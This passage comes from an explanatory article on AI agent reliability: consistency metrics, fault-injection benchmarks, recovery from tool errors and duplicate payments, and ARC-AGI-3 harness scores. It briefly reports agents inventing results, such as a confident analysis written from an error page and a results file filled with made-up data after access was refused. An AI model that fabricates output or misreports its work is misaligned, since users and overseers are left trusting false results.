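Reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models before them but no more reliable. GPT-5.5 scored 62.8% for accuracy and 0.61 for consistency on GAIA, compared with 79.5% and 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Agents use the open web to answer GAIA's questions, and they can approach a task there in many more ways than in a small booking system like τ-bench's.

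The next table shows progress on τ-bench, using figures from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
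| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

These figures rest on only 26 tasks, because the other 24 airline tasks had errors. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and keys that contradicted the airline's policy, such as one that required cancelling a flight the policy says can't be cancelled. The published numbers exactly fit three runs per task, rather than the five in the paper's protocol. The accuracies in the table match 16, 47 and 62 successes out of 78 runs, and the consistency scores match mixed results on seven tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. Accuracy nearly quadrupled from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, while the number of tasks with mixed results fell by two. The difference of one task between the two GPT models could easily be chance.

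How far reliability lags also depends on how one measures progress. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose by 19 percentage points and reliability by 0.08. Relative to the room left for improvement, these gains are similar, since the newer model eliminated 48% of the failures and about 40% of the distance to a perfect reliability score. The lack of progress on GAIA is better evidence for the researchers' claim, because a score that hasn't risen shows no improvement on any scale.

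The researchers found that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order. They call this "what but not when" and interpret it as a weakness in planning. However, the order score can never be higher than the mix score, because the difference between two runs' mixes of actions sets a minimum number of edits needed to make them match, and runs with the same mix can still differ in order. Only the size of the gap between the two scores is therefore evidence about the agents.

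Most agents scored close to 1 on fault robustness, but the test was mild. The harness selects 20% of tool calls for a fault. In the published pseudocode, it then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of all calls end in a visible error. An agent that makes ten calls has an 81% chance of never meeting one. (Experiments that isolate recovery give a better idea of how agents handle errors.)

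Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. GPT-4o rewrote each task the way a hurried person might type it, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, but kept all the information. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question can start a completely different web search, whereas a booking system gives it few ways to go wrong.

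Newer models also became better at estimating their overall success rate, but they improved less at telling which tasks they had got wrong. A model that correctly estimates a 70% success rate may still be unable to tell its user which 30% of tasks to check. On τ-bench, discrimination (the ability to tell successes from failures) rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but on GAIA it stagnated or fell.

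### Are the scores independent of accuracy?

Across the 15 agents, the tracker's overall score has a correlation of about 0.92 with accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with Rabanser and colleagues' description of their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. For the separate dimensions, the correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness.

When agents are overconfident, the Brier score depends directly on accuracy, so the correlation between accuracy and reliability may not just reflect companies happening to improve both together. If an agent reports 100% confidence after every task, its Brier score equals its accuracy. Such an agent would double its predictability score by going from 40% to 80% accuracy, even if it got no better at recognizing its failures. In principle, an agent with low accuracy can still get a high Brier score. Claude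 3 Haiku has an accuracy of 16.7% over the two benchmarks and a Brier score of 0.43, but it would have scored about 0.86 by reporting 17% confidence every time.

Outcome consistency depends on accuracy in a different way. An agent scores 0 only if it has a 50% chance of success on every task, which is impossible for an agent that solves 80% of tasks. The lowest possible score at accuracy $a$ is $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.36 at either 20% or 80%. This favors very weak and very strong agents. In the tracker, the four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87 and the least accurate one scores 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest score, 0.55.

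Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models are not uniformly more consistent than smaller ones, and suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem. But a small model that fails nearly every task also gets a high consistency score, because its outcomes rarely change. The tracker's combined figures imply an outcome consistency on GAIA of about 0.84 for Claude 3 Haiku, which has 13% accuracy, and about 0.59 for GPT-5.5, which has 63%. Rabanser and colleagues also cite consistent failure to explain why some models become more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

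On τ-bench, Haiku and GPT-5.5 can be compared more fairly, because their accuracies of 20.5% and 79.5% are equally far from 50%. GPT-5.5 is slightly more consistent. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this, so some of the extra variation in those models may come from the setting.

Errors in a benchmark can also raise consistency scores. If the answer key is wrong, an agent may fail every time and so get a perfect score for consistency. An earlier version of the GAIA harness couldn't open spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that needed one. It also let agents find some answers in a stored file or on websites that copy the benchmark, which would make success look consistent. The team has fixed these problems.

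The metrics still measure something that accuracy doesn't. The agent with 50.3% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.80, while one with 52.8% has 0.73, mainly because the second agent is less robust and worse at judging its own work. But the overall score still partly depends on accuracy, so comparing agents of similar accuracy is safer than comparing an old model with a new one.

### The researchers' own doubts

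Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons in *New Paper* why they could be wrong. One is that they chose the dimensions and metrics themselves, though they fixed the list before running the experiments so that the results couldn't influence it. Another is that accuracy might become so high that the pattern of the remaining failures stops mattering. They think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy in high-stakes work without supervision, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it.

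Their third reason is that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. Extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years. The researchers reject this projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That is plausible, but 78 runs are far too few to check it, just as METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% time horizon.

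The study also used only one harness for each benchmark. Results could differ with a harness that makes an agent follow a fixed plan or check its work before finishing.

### When different routes are harmless

An agent that takes a different route each time loses points for trajectory consistency, even if it always succeeds. This penalty makes sense when someone has to audit the agent's work or predict its costs, but less sense for brainstorming, where identical output would be a fault. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the total score where variety is useful.

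Even in routine work, much variation is harmless. An agent helping Mei Davis might look up either her order or the prices first, and neither lookup changes anything. But the sequence of actions that change the database can matter a great deal. If the agent exchanges the office chair first, the shop's rules no longer allow it to return the water bottle. The trajectory metrics treat these two kinds of variation alike.

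In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose giving more weight to differences near the end of a run. They argue that early differences often come from an agent gathering information, while late ones suggest that it still hasn't decided what to do. This is better than weighting all differences equally, but a step's position is only a rough guide to its consequences. An agent can cancel the wrong booking on its second step, or spend its last five steps rereading a file. On benchmarks like τ-bench, where the tools that change the database are already separate from those that only read it, evaluators could compare only the changes.

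## Recovery from tool failures and mistakes

Some of the variation between runs comes from things that go wrong along the way, such as a website that stops responding or a command with a typo in it. Whether the run still succeeds then depends on how well the agent recovers. Suppose an agent is moving a customer's appointment. It has cancelled the old one, and now the booking tool returns an error. To recover, the agent has to:

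1. notice that the new booking failed
2. find the cause, which could be a taken slot, a service that is down or a date in the wrong format
3. work out what has already changed, since the customer now has no appointment at all
4. choose whether to try again, switch to another tool, undo the cancellation, or stop and tell the customer
5. verify that the customer ends up with exactly one appointment.

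An agent can fail at any of these steps, and a score for the whole task doesn't show which. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by GPT-4 and o1 and assigned each one to a single category, which gives a rough idea of where the agents failed.

| Category | What the agent did | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | Kept doing something that made no progress, without trying another approach | 12 | 2 |
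| Abandoning the task early | Submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer partway through | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect reasoning | Made a wrong calculation or inference at a crucial step | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or tool choice | Made an unworkable plan or picked unsuitable tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | | 1 | 1 |

METR ran GPT-4 and o1 in different harnesses, which may explain part of the drop in repeated actions. GPT-4's harness executed the one command the model proposed, while o1's had the model propose six commands and rate them, which may have broken some loops by itself. Both models are now old, so the counts are mainly of historical interest.

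### Kinds of fault

A tool fault can be announced, with an error message, or silent, with a normal-looking but wrong result. Either kind can be temporary or last for the whole run, and the agent should respond differently in each case.

| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The service reports too many requests. Wait, then repeat the call if a repeat is safe. | The service refuses access. Find another permitted route, or stop and report the problem. |
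| Silent | One price lookup returns −£40. Recognise that the price is impossible and look it up again. | Every lookup returns −£40. Use another source, or stop and say that the price is unreliable. |

An agent usually can't tell from one failure whether a fault is permanent. If retrying is safe, it can try once or twice more before treating the fault as permanent.

The agent's own call may also be at fault. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gives the example of an edit command that fails because the agent left the text to be replaced blank. Repeating the command can't work, but the agent can tell from the error message what to fix. With other messages, the right response is less clear. If a file is missing, the agent might need to look in another folder, run another command or tell the user.

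Silent faults also cause problems outside tests. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent received a stored error page as if it were the content it had requested, and wrote a confident, invented analysis. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures.

### Fault injection and its scoring problem

Real faults occur too irregularly to compare agents fairly, so evaluators cause them on purpose, a method called fault injection. Software between the agent and its tools replaces some results with error messages or wrong data.

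The obvious score is success with fault injection divided by success without it, but this can make an agent look much better at recovery than it is. Suppose an agent normally completes 80% of its runs. With fault injection turned on, half of the runs meet a fault, and the agent completes 40% of those. Its overall success rate is $0.5\times80\%+0.5\times40\%=60\%$, so the ratio is 0.75. On the runs that met a fault, however, success fell from 80% to 40%, a ratio of 0.5. In general, if $q$ is the share of runs that meet a fault, $S_0$ the normal success rate and $S_f$ the success rate on faulted runs, then

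$$\frac{S_{\text{overall}}}{S_0}=1-q\left(1-\frac{S_f}{S_0}\right)$$

If only one run in ten met a fault, the same agent would score 0.95. (The fault-robustness ratio in the twelve-metric reliability profile has this weakness.)

Looking only at faulted runs can overstate the harm faults do, because long runs make more tool calls, and so meet more faults, and are often harder to begin with. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of fault-free runs and 40% of faulted runs. Faults appear to halve its success rate, but if the faulted runs would have succeeded only 60% of the time without faults, the faults reduced it by a third.

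ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), sets in advance where a fault will occur. It breaks a tool that the task needs. If several tools would do the job, it breaks the first one the agent picks, so the agent can't avoid the fault by a lucky choice. The recovery rate counts only runs in which the agent encountered the fault.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) runs every task twice, with and without a fault, and counts recovery only where the fault-free run succeeded. This excludes tasks the agent couldn't do anyway, but the result is hard to interpret if the agent is inconsistent. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt would score 80%, not 100%, even if the faults did no harm. A second fault-free run of each task would show what score to expect from harmless faults.

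Random faults can also reward the wrong behaviour, because an agent that retries everything looks skilful if a fault happens to clear at the next call. A sensible retry can also look like a mistake if a new fault occurs. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore control which routes work in each run, an approach they call controlled solvability. The original route still works in some runs, the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool in others, and every route is blocked in the rest.

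The Amazon researchers tested seven open models on ten sets of customer-service and tool-use tasks. Faults lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The one exception and several of the smallest drops could be due to chance. The test is deliberately harsh, with a 40% chance of a random fault on each unblocked call, up to five per run. One small model completed about 64% of the tasks without faults, 53% with a 5% chance of a fault, and 22% with a 40% chance. The large drops are therefore evidence of a weakness, but they don't predict how often an agent would fail with ordinary, mostly reliable tools.

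### Silent faults and misplaced trust

ToolMaze has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task comes in five versions, one without a fault and one for each kind of fault in the table above. Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71%. The next table gives their success rates with faults. In the rows marked "warned", the instructions included a warning that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover.

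| | Announced, temporary | Announced, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

Announced temporary faults hardly affected Claude when it had been warned. Silent faults did far more damage, even though a model only needs to repeat the call when the fault is temporary. The warning raised Gemini's success on these faults from 7% to 43%, so much of the problem was that Gemini didn't question the data. Once it did, it could often recover, but even with the warning, it failed more than half the time.

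Zhu and colleagues also measure how wasteful a recovery is. If the shortest repair takes $c^*$ tool calls and the agent takes $c$, a successful recovery scores $1-c^*/c$ and a failed one scores 1, so lower is better. An agent that uses five calls where three would do scores 0.4. The published average includes runs that never reached the fault, with a score of zero, so an agent that fails before it reaches the faulty tool can look efficient.

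In one study, recovery improved much more slowly with model size than ordinary success did. For every tenfold increase in size, ordinary success rose by 17.9 percentage points and recovery by 4.9. The comparison covers only six open models from four developers, and these differ in much more than size, so it is weak evidence that larger models won't solve the problem.

Software can catch some silent faults for the agent. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor learns rules from normal runs, such as "prices are always positive". When a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes the result to the agent with a note that names the rule and lists other tools the agent could use. On 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent faults, the note raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four DeepSeek and Qwen models.

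Most of the gain seems to have come from the list of tools, since it disappeared when Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list. Replacing the specific diagnosis with a general caution made no detectable difference. The monitor also depends on having the right rules. It detected only 46% of the faults that were modelled on real incidents and fell outside the patterns it had learned. A rule requiring positive numbers, for example, would not catch a wrong price that looks plausible.

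Silent faults are sometimes less harmful than explicit errors. In Bench2Robust, a small model completed 34% of the runs in which a tool returned a false fact, but only 6% of those with a server error. This is probably because a server error stops the action, while a false fact changes only what the agent reads. The task can still succeed if the agent never uses that fact, but otherwise later steps build on the mistake, as they did when vending-machine agents wrongly believed that a delivery had arrived.

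### A payment that times out

The most dangerous errors leave the agent unsure what has already happened. Sah and colleagues describe an agent that renews a customer's subscription. The payment company takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. It would see the same timeout if the request had never reached the company.

If an agent retries an unconfirmed payment, it may charge the customer twice. This can be worse than failing, because once the agent gets a confirmation and reports success, nobody has a reason to look for a duplicate charge. If it had stopped and reported that the payment was unconfirmed, someone would have had a reason to check. A test that checks only whether the subscription is active would pass the agent that charged twice and fail the one that stopped, even if stopping was the safer choice.

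The agent can avoid the double charge by checking for the payment before it retries. The payment company can also prevent it with an idempotency key, a label that identifies the intended payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the company's server doesn't charge again.

Undoing the damage from a mistake can be hard. Some actions are reversible, such as renaming a file. Others can only be compensated for. If an agent charges a customer by mistake, it can refund the money, but the customer may already have gone overdrawn. A sent email can't be unsent. Before acting, an agent therefore has to consider whether it can undo the action.

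UndoBench contains 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios from eight kinds of business software, including payments, databases and cloud services. In the main study, two small Llama models each attempted 12 of the workflows, both without a fault and with one in which the confirmation was lost after the change had gone through. They succeeded in 83.5% of the fault-free runs. Where the fault-free run succeeded, they recovered in 46.7% of the matching faulted runs. When the harness simply retried, 53.3% of the faulted runs produced a duplicate, such as a second charge.

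Stronger models also had trouble recovering. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 79% of their combined fault-free runs, but recovered in only 21% of runs with a fault when the harness simply retried. Their recovery rate depended on when the fault occurred. The next table gives the rates for the four workflows where the researchers could test all three timings.

| What happens after an error | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, before confirmation |
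|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Retrying a failed tool call is fine if the call hasn't changed anything yet. If the change has already happened, checking for it before retrying helps a great deal. An idempotency key, which lets the server recognize a repeated request, helps only if the server supports it, and many didn't. When Sah and colleagues added key support to all 12 workflows, recovery after a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates.

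Faults partway through a change were the hardest. The 26% came entirely from a cloud workflow, where a check showed that the new service was already running, so the agent could go on to direct users to it. In a workflow using Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, the interrupted command left behind a lock file that blocked every later attempt. The agent had no way to finish or undo the change, even if it knew the change was incomplete.

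UndoBench is a small preprint by four independent researchers, and its many runs cover only 12 workflows. In the main study, the benefit of idempotency keys over plain retrying could be anywhere from zero to 24 percentage points. The researchers added the check-then-retry method after seeing the main results. The harness did much of the retrying, so the low recovery rates reflect its retry rule as well as the model's judgement. A better payment system may therefore prevent more double charges than a better model would.

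### When advice helps and when it hurts

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, November 2026) found less support for giving every agent recovery advice than ToolMaze's warning might suggest. Agents had to read files, open an issue and write a report in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. When agents tried to finish with steps missing, half got a neutral message inviting them to take another turn, and the others got a list of the missing steps and advice on how to proceed.

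| Model | Effect of advice on success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −8.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.1 |

Missing results make the last two figures inconclusive. All 20 cases in which GPT-4o mini succeeded only with the neutral message involved rate limits, which clear within seconds. The advised agents all received the message and still had their tools, but never used them again. The advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. That instruction may have caused the early stops, but Gupta couldn't separate its effect from that of the rest of the message.

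The chance to continue may matter more than the advice. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o mini fully succeeded in 21 of 48 runs with rate limits. Adding either one automatic retry or the neutral message raised this to 46.

Results for newer models were mixed. In one study, advice lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success by 7.9 points. In later runs with a revised policy, Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case whose outcome was known, with or without advice, so these cases were too easy to show whether advice helps such models. The revised advice helped GPT-4o mini, which reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs, compared with 72 with the neutral message, but the advice also included information that the neutral group didn't get. AgentFaultBench is a single-author preprint. No human reviewers have checked its automatic labels, and its code and full records aren't public. The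 prompt supplies the text of the issue and the report, so the tasks mainly test whether an agent follows a procedure.

The location of an error message can matter as much as its content. Woo and colleagues, also in November, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Normally, a failed tool call returns its error as a tool message. When that error was temporary and the right response was to repeat the call, five of the first six models did so at most 37% of the time. When the researchers removed the failed call and described it in the user's message instead, they almost always repeated it.

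But removing the failed call also made models more likely to continue when they should have stopped. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors when the failed call was left in, but after only 2% when it was removed. A smaller Llama model had the same problem, and stopped in none of 60 cases even when the note included an instruction not to call any tool again. The larger model stopped every time when the failed call was kept and the note came after it in a new user message.

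This format, with a sentence of guidance, raised success on ToolMaze's announced errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on another benchmark of 24 longer tasks. The software that added the guidance also had to identify the type of error, and it did so correctly for only 30% of ToolMaze's announced errors. A version given the exact fault did better still, by about 17 to 19 points. These results come from three model families and from runs without the usual randomness in word choice. Woo and colleagues point out that the guidance to repeat a call would be dangerous for payments.

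Recovery advice can also do harm when nothing is wrong. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents' own mistakes, such as invalid commands, loops and claims that don't match what is on the screen. On a simulated shopping site, one agent with recovery tips always in view found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it. Another agent got out of a search loop after a warning that the page hadn't changed. In a later task, the same warning appeared while the agent was correctly selecting product options, and the agent left the page and lost its selections.

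Sentry shows a tip only when it detects a matching failure. To test this, Ji and colleagues copied 200 runs at the moment of a detected failure and gave the tip to only one copy in each pair. Agents recovered from the immediate problem in 33.5% of cases without the tip and 60.5% with it, but final scores were higher with the tip in only 74 pairs, the same in 101 and lower in 25. Sentry's own checker classified the immediate recoveries, though its results matched those of human reviewers about 82% of the time.

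Information about alternatives helped in Bench2Robust as well. A small model's success rate on runs with faults rose from 20% to 37% when it received a list of substitute tools, rules for retrying and records of what had worked before. But when a tool returned a false fact, the same information lowered the success rate from 34% to 29%. The researchers didn't test the list and the rules separately, so it isn't clear which helped.

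### Giving credit for stopping

If every route is blocked, an agent should stop and report that it can't complete the task. A score that counts only completed tasks leaves this out. Suppose 20 of 100 test cases are unsolvable. One agent completes the other 80 and correctly stops on these 20, while another completes the same 80 and invents results for the rest. Both score 80%. Counting correct stops as successes would raise the first agent's score to 100%, but it would also give 20% to an agent that gave up on every case.

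Evaluators therefore need to measure both the share of solvable tasks that an agent completes and the share of unsolvable tasks on which it stops and accurately reports the problem. An agent that always gives up would score 0% on the first measure and up to 100% on the second.

Benchmarks differ in how they score agents that cannot complete a task because of a fault. A quarter of ToolMaze's tasks offer no alternative route, and if the fault is permanent, stopping counts as success. An agent that stopped at every permanent error could therefore score up to 25%, close to the 27% that Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved on announced permanent errors when it was not warned in advance. In one of AgentFaultBench's six conditions, by contrast, the agent loses permission partway through, and every such run counts as a failure even if the agent reports honestly.

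Bench2Robust uses blocked tasks in training but leaves them out of its evaluation, because the tests it builds on give no credit for stopping. Its results therefore can't show whether agents stop when they should. Chen and colleagues also chose not to reward stopping in training, in case agents learned to give up too soon, which is a reasonable concern given how GPT-4o mini responded to rate limits.

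In a small test by Woo and colleagues, with only six tasks, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without added guidance, the agent using Qwen3-32B reported the problem in half of its runs and wrote a results file with invented data in the other half. With the guidance, it reported the problem every time and invented nothing, and so did the agent using the smaller Qwen3-8B. A count of completed tasks would not show this difference, because no run could succeed.

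To stop correctly, an agent must also report accurately what it has already changed. The agent moving an appointment could stop at the right moment and still do harm by reporting only that the new booking had failed, because the customer would assume the old appointment still stood.

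## Unfamiliar and changing environments

An agent whose booking tool breaks still knows what a booking is and what the customer wants. In a game without instructions, an agent doesn't know the rules or even what counts as winning. In a live inbox, it may know every rule, but a new message can arrive while it is still thinking about the last one. The earlier equation $s_{t+1}=E(s_t,a_t)$ helps to separate these cases. With a faulty tool, $E$ departs from behaviour that the agent already understands. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent has to discover $E$ by acting. In a changing one, the next state also depends on the time $\tau_t$ that the agent spends before it acts:

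$$s_{t+1}=E(s_t,a_t,\tau_t)$$

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games, 25 public and 110 private. In each game, as described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, though each game accepts only some of these actions. The agent learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do, what the shapes represent or what counts as winning.

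An agent might press a key, see a blue square move, and find that the square stops at grey cells. It could then guess that the goal is to move the square to the only other blue cell on the grid. If nothing happens when the square gets there, the agent has to think of another goal and test it.

The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resembling existing video games. Players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. An easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The game changes only when the player moves, so an agent can think for any length of time before each move.

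### A score based on human actions

ARC Prize paid members of the public to play, with ten people trying each game. It included a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The often-repeated statement that humans can solve 100% of the games follows from this rule, and doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games.

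The score rewards learning a game in few moves. For each level, ARC Prize takes the people who completed it and uses the action count of the one in the middle, or just above, as the baseline $h$. If the agent completes the level in $a$ actions, its level score is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. The cap stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper's text gives 115% as the highest possible level score, but its formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%.)

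Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the game score is

$$G=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The overall score is the average over all games.

This score can differ a lot from the share of levels completed. Suppose one agent matches the human baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck, scoring 6/15, or 40%. Another completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each, and scores 25%. Someone who only wanted the game finished would prefer the second agent, despite its lower score.

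ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise trial and error. In a 2025 preview with three hidden games, the winning entry scored 12.58%. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the image, and explored until it found something that worked.

### One model with two harnesses

The scores below are for the semi-private games, the 55 private ones that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

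| Model | Tested | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The first score is very low even allowing for the harsh formula. An agent that matched the human baseline on the tutorial level of every five-level game and then stopped would have scored 6.7%.

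The early scores partly reflected how little the models could remember. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games in July, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the short notes accompanying them, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most about 42 grids of 4,096 cells each.

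OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With these settings, the same model, Sol, scored 38.3% instead of 13.3% and produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's settings for retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different levels of reasoning effort, including these:

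| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort mattered a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other. The bottom row casts doubt on retained reasoning as the explanation for the gain. If Astra does no private reasoning at that effort level, it has none to retain, and the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. ARC Prize didn't publish a test of each harness setting on its own.

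The best result also cost less than the best one in the Standard harness ($18,817 compared with $26,098). It still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### Does the score belong to the model?

ARC Prize's original policy was to report official scores without any special harness, because it held that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help with a new task. It had evidence that such help can make scores misleading. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game in the wider public set, but stayed at 0% on another. Scores obtained with such a harness partly reflect how well its builders understood the kind of game being tested. To make the same point, ARC Prize built a harness with as much human intelligence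 in it as possible, which scored 95.3% on the public games, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

OpenAI's settings are different, because they contain nothing about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that after OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that models are not tested under equal conditions when companies use different settings, but he considers this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

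Critics still objected to the headline figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. TNW also corrected its own coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but TNW points out that it uses documented features open to any developer. Both descriptions can be right, since any OpenAI customer can turn these features on but a competitor can't apply them to its own model.

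For a customer, 99.9% is the more useful figure, because the settings come with the model and lower the bill. Comparing 7.8% with 62.7% better shows how much OpenAI's models improved between July and September. That comparison still reflects more than the models' ability to learn games, because OpenAI trains them to keep their reasoning and the Standard harness removes it. A model can compensate by writing good notes, and Astra's were unusually precise. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step stood for the colour of a moving part. Some of the rise may therefore come from better note-taking, which also mattered in the simulated businesses.

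Other changes in the set-up can alter the task itself. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats ARC-AGI-3 as a different environment when its description changes or its images are removed, even if the underlying game is the same. A score for an unfamiliar environment therefore needs a record of what the agent was told, could see and could remember.

### Claims that adaptation was out of reach

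When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March, it argued that AI systems could follow instructions but could not yet "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt" in new situations. It also expected that an AI that could finish a game would still need far more actions than a person. In September, with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now says its expectation holds only for brute-force methods. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

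Agents built on language models can therefore learn unfamiliar rules by acting, at least in small games with fixed rules. A score near zero is also a poor guide to what is possible. Little more than five months separated the scores of 0.50% and 62.7%, and Sol's public score tripled without any change to the model.

However, companies may have trained their models for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training a plausible reason for Opus 5's jump, which Anthropic hadn't explained. ARC Prize believes that something similar happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not the companies intended it. In one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for colours although the prompt never mentioned them. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, so memorising the public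 games wouldn't be enough. But a company could generate thousands of other new games and train a model on them, which would teach it how to approach such games in general. Whether this counts as adaptation or preparation is partly a matter of definition, but in practice it matters more to users whether the skill extends beyond games.

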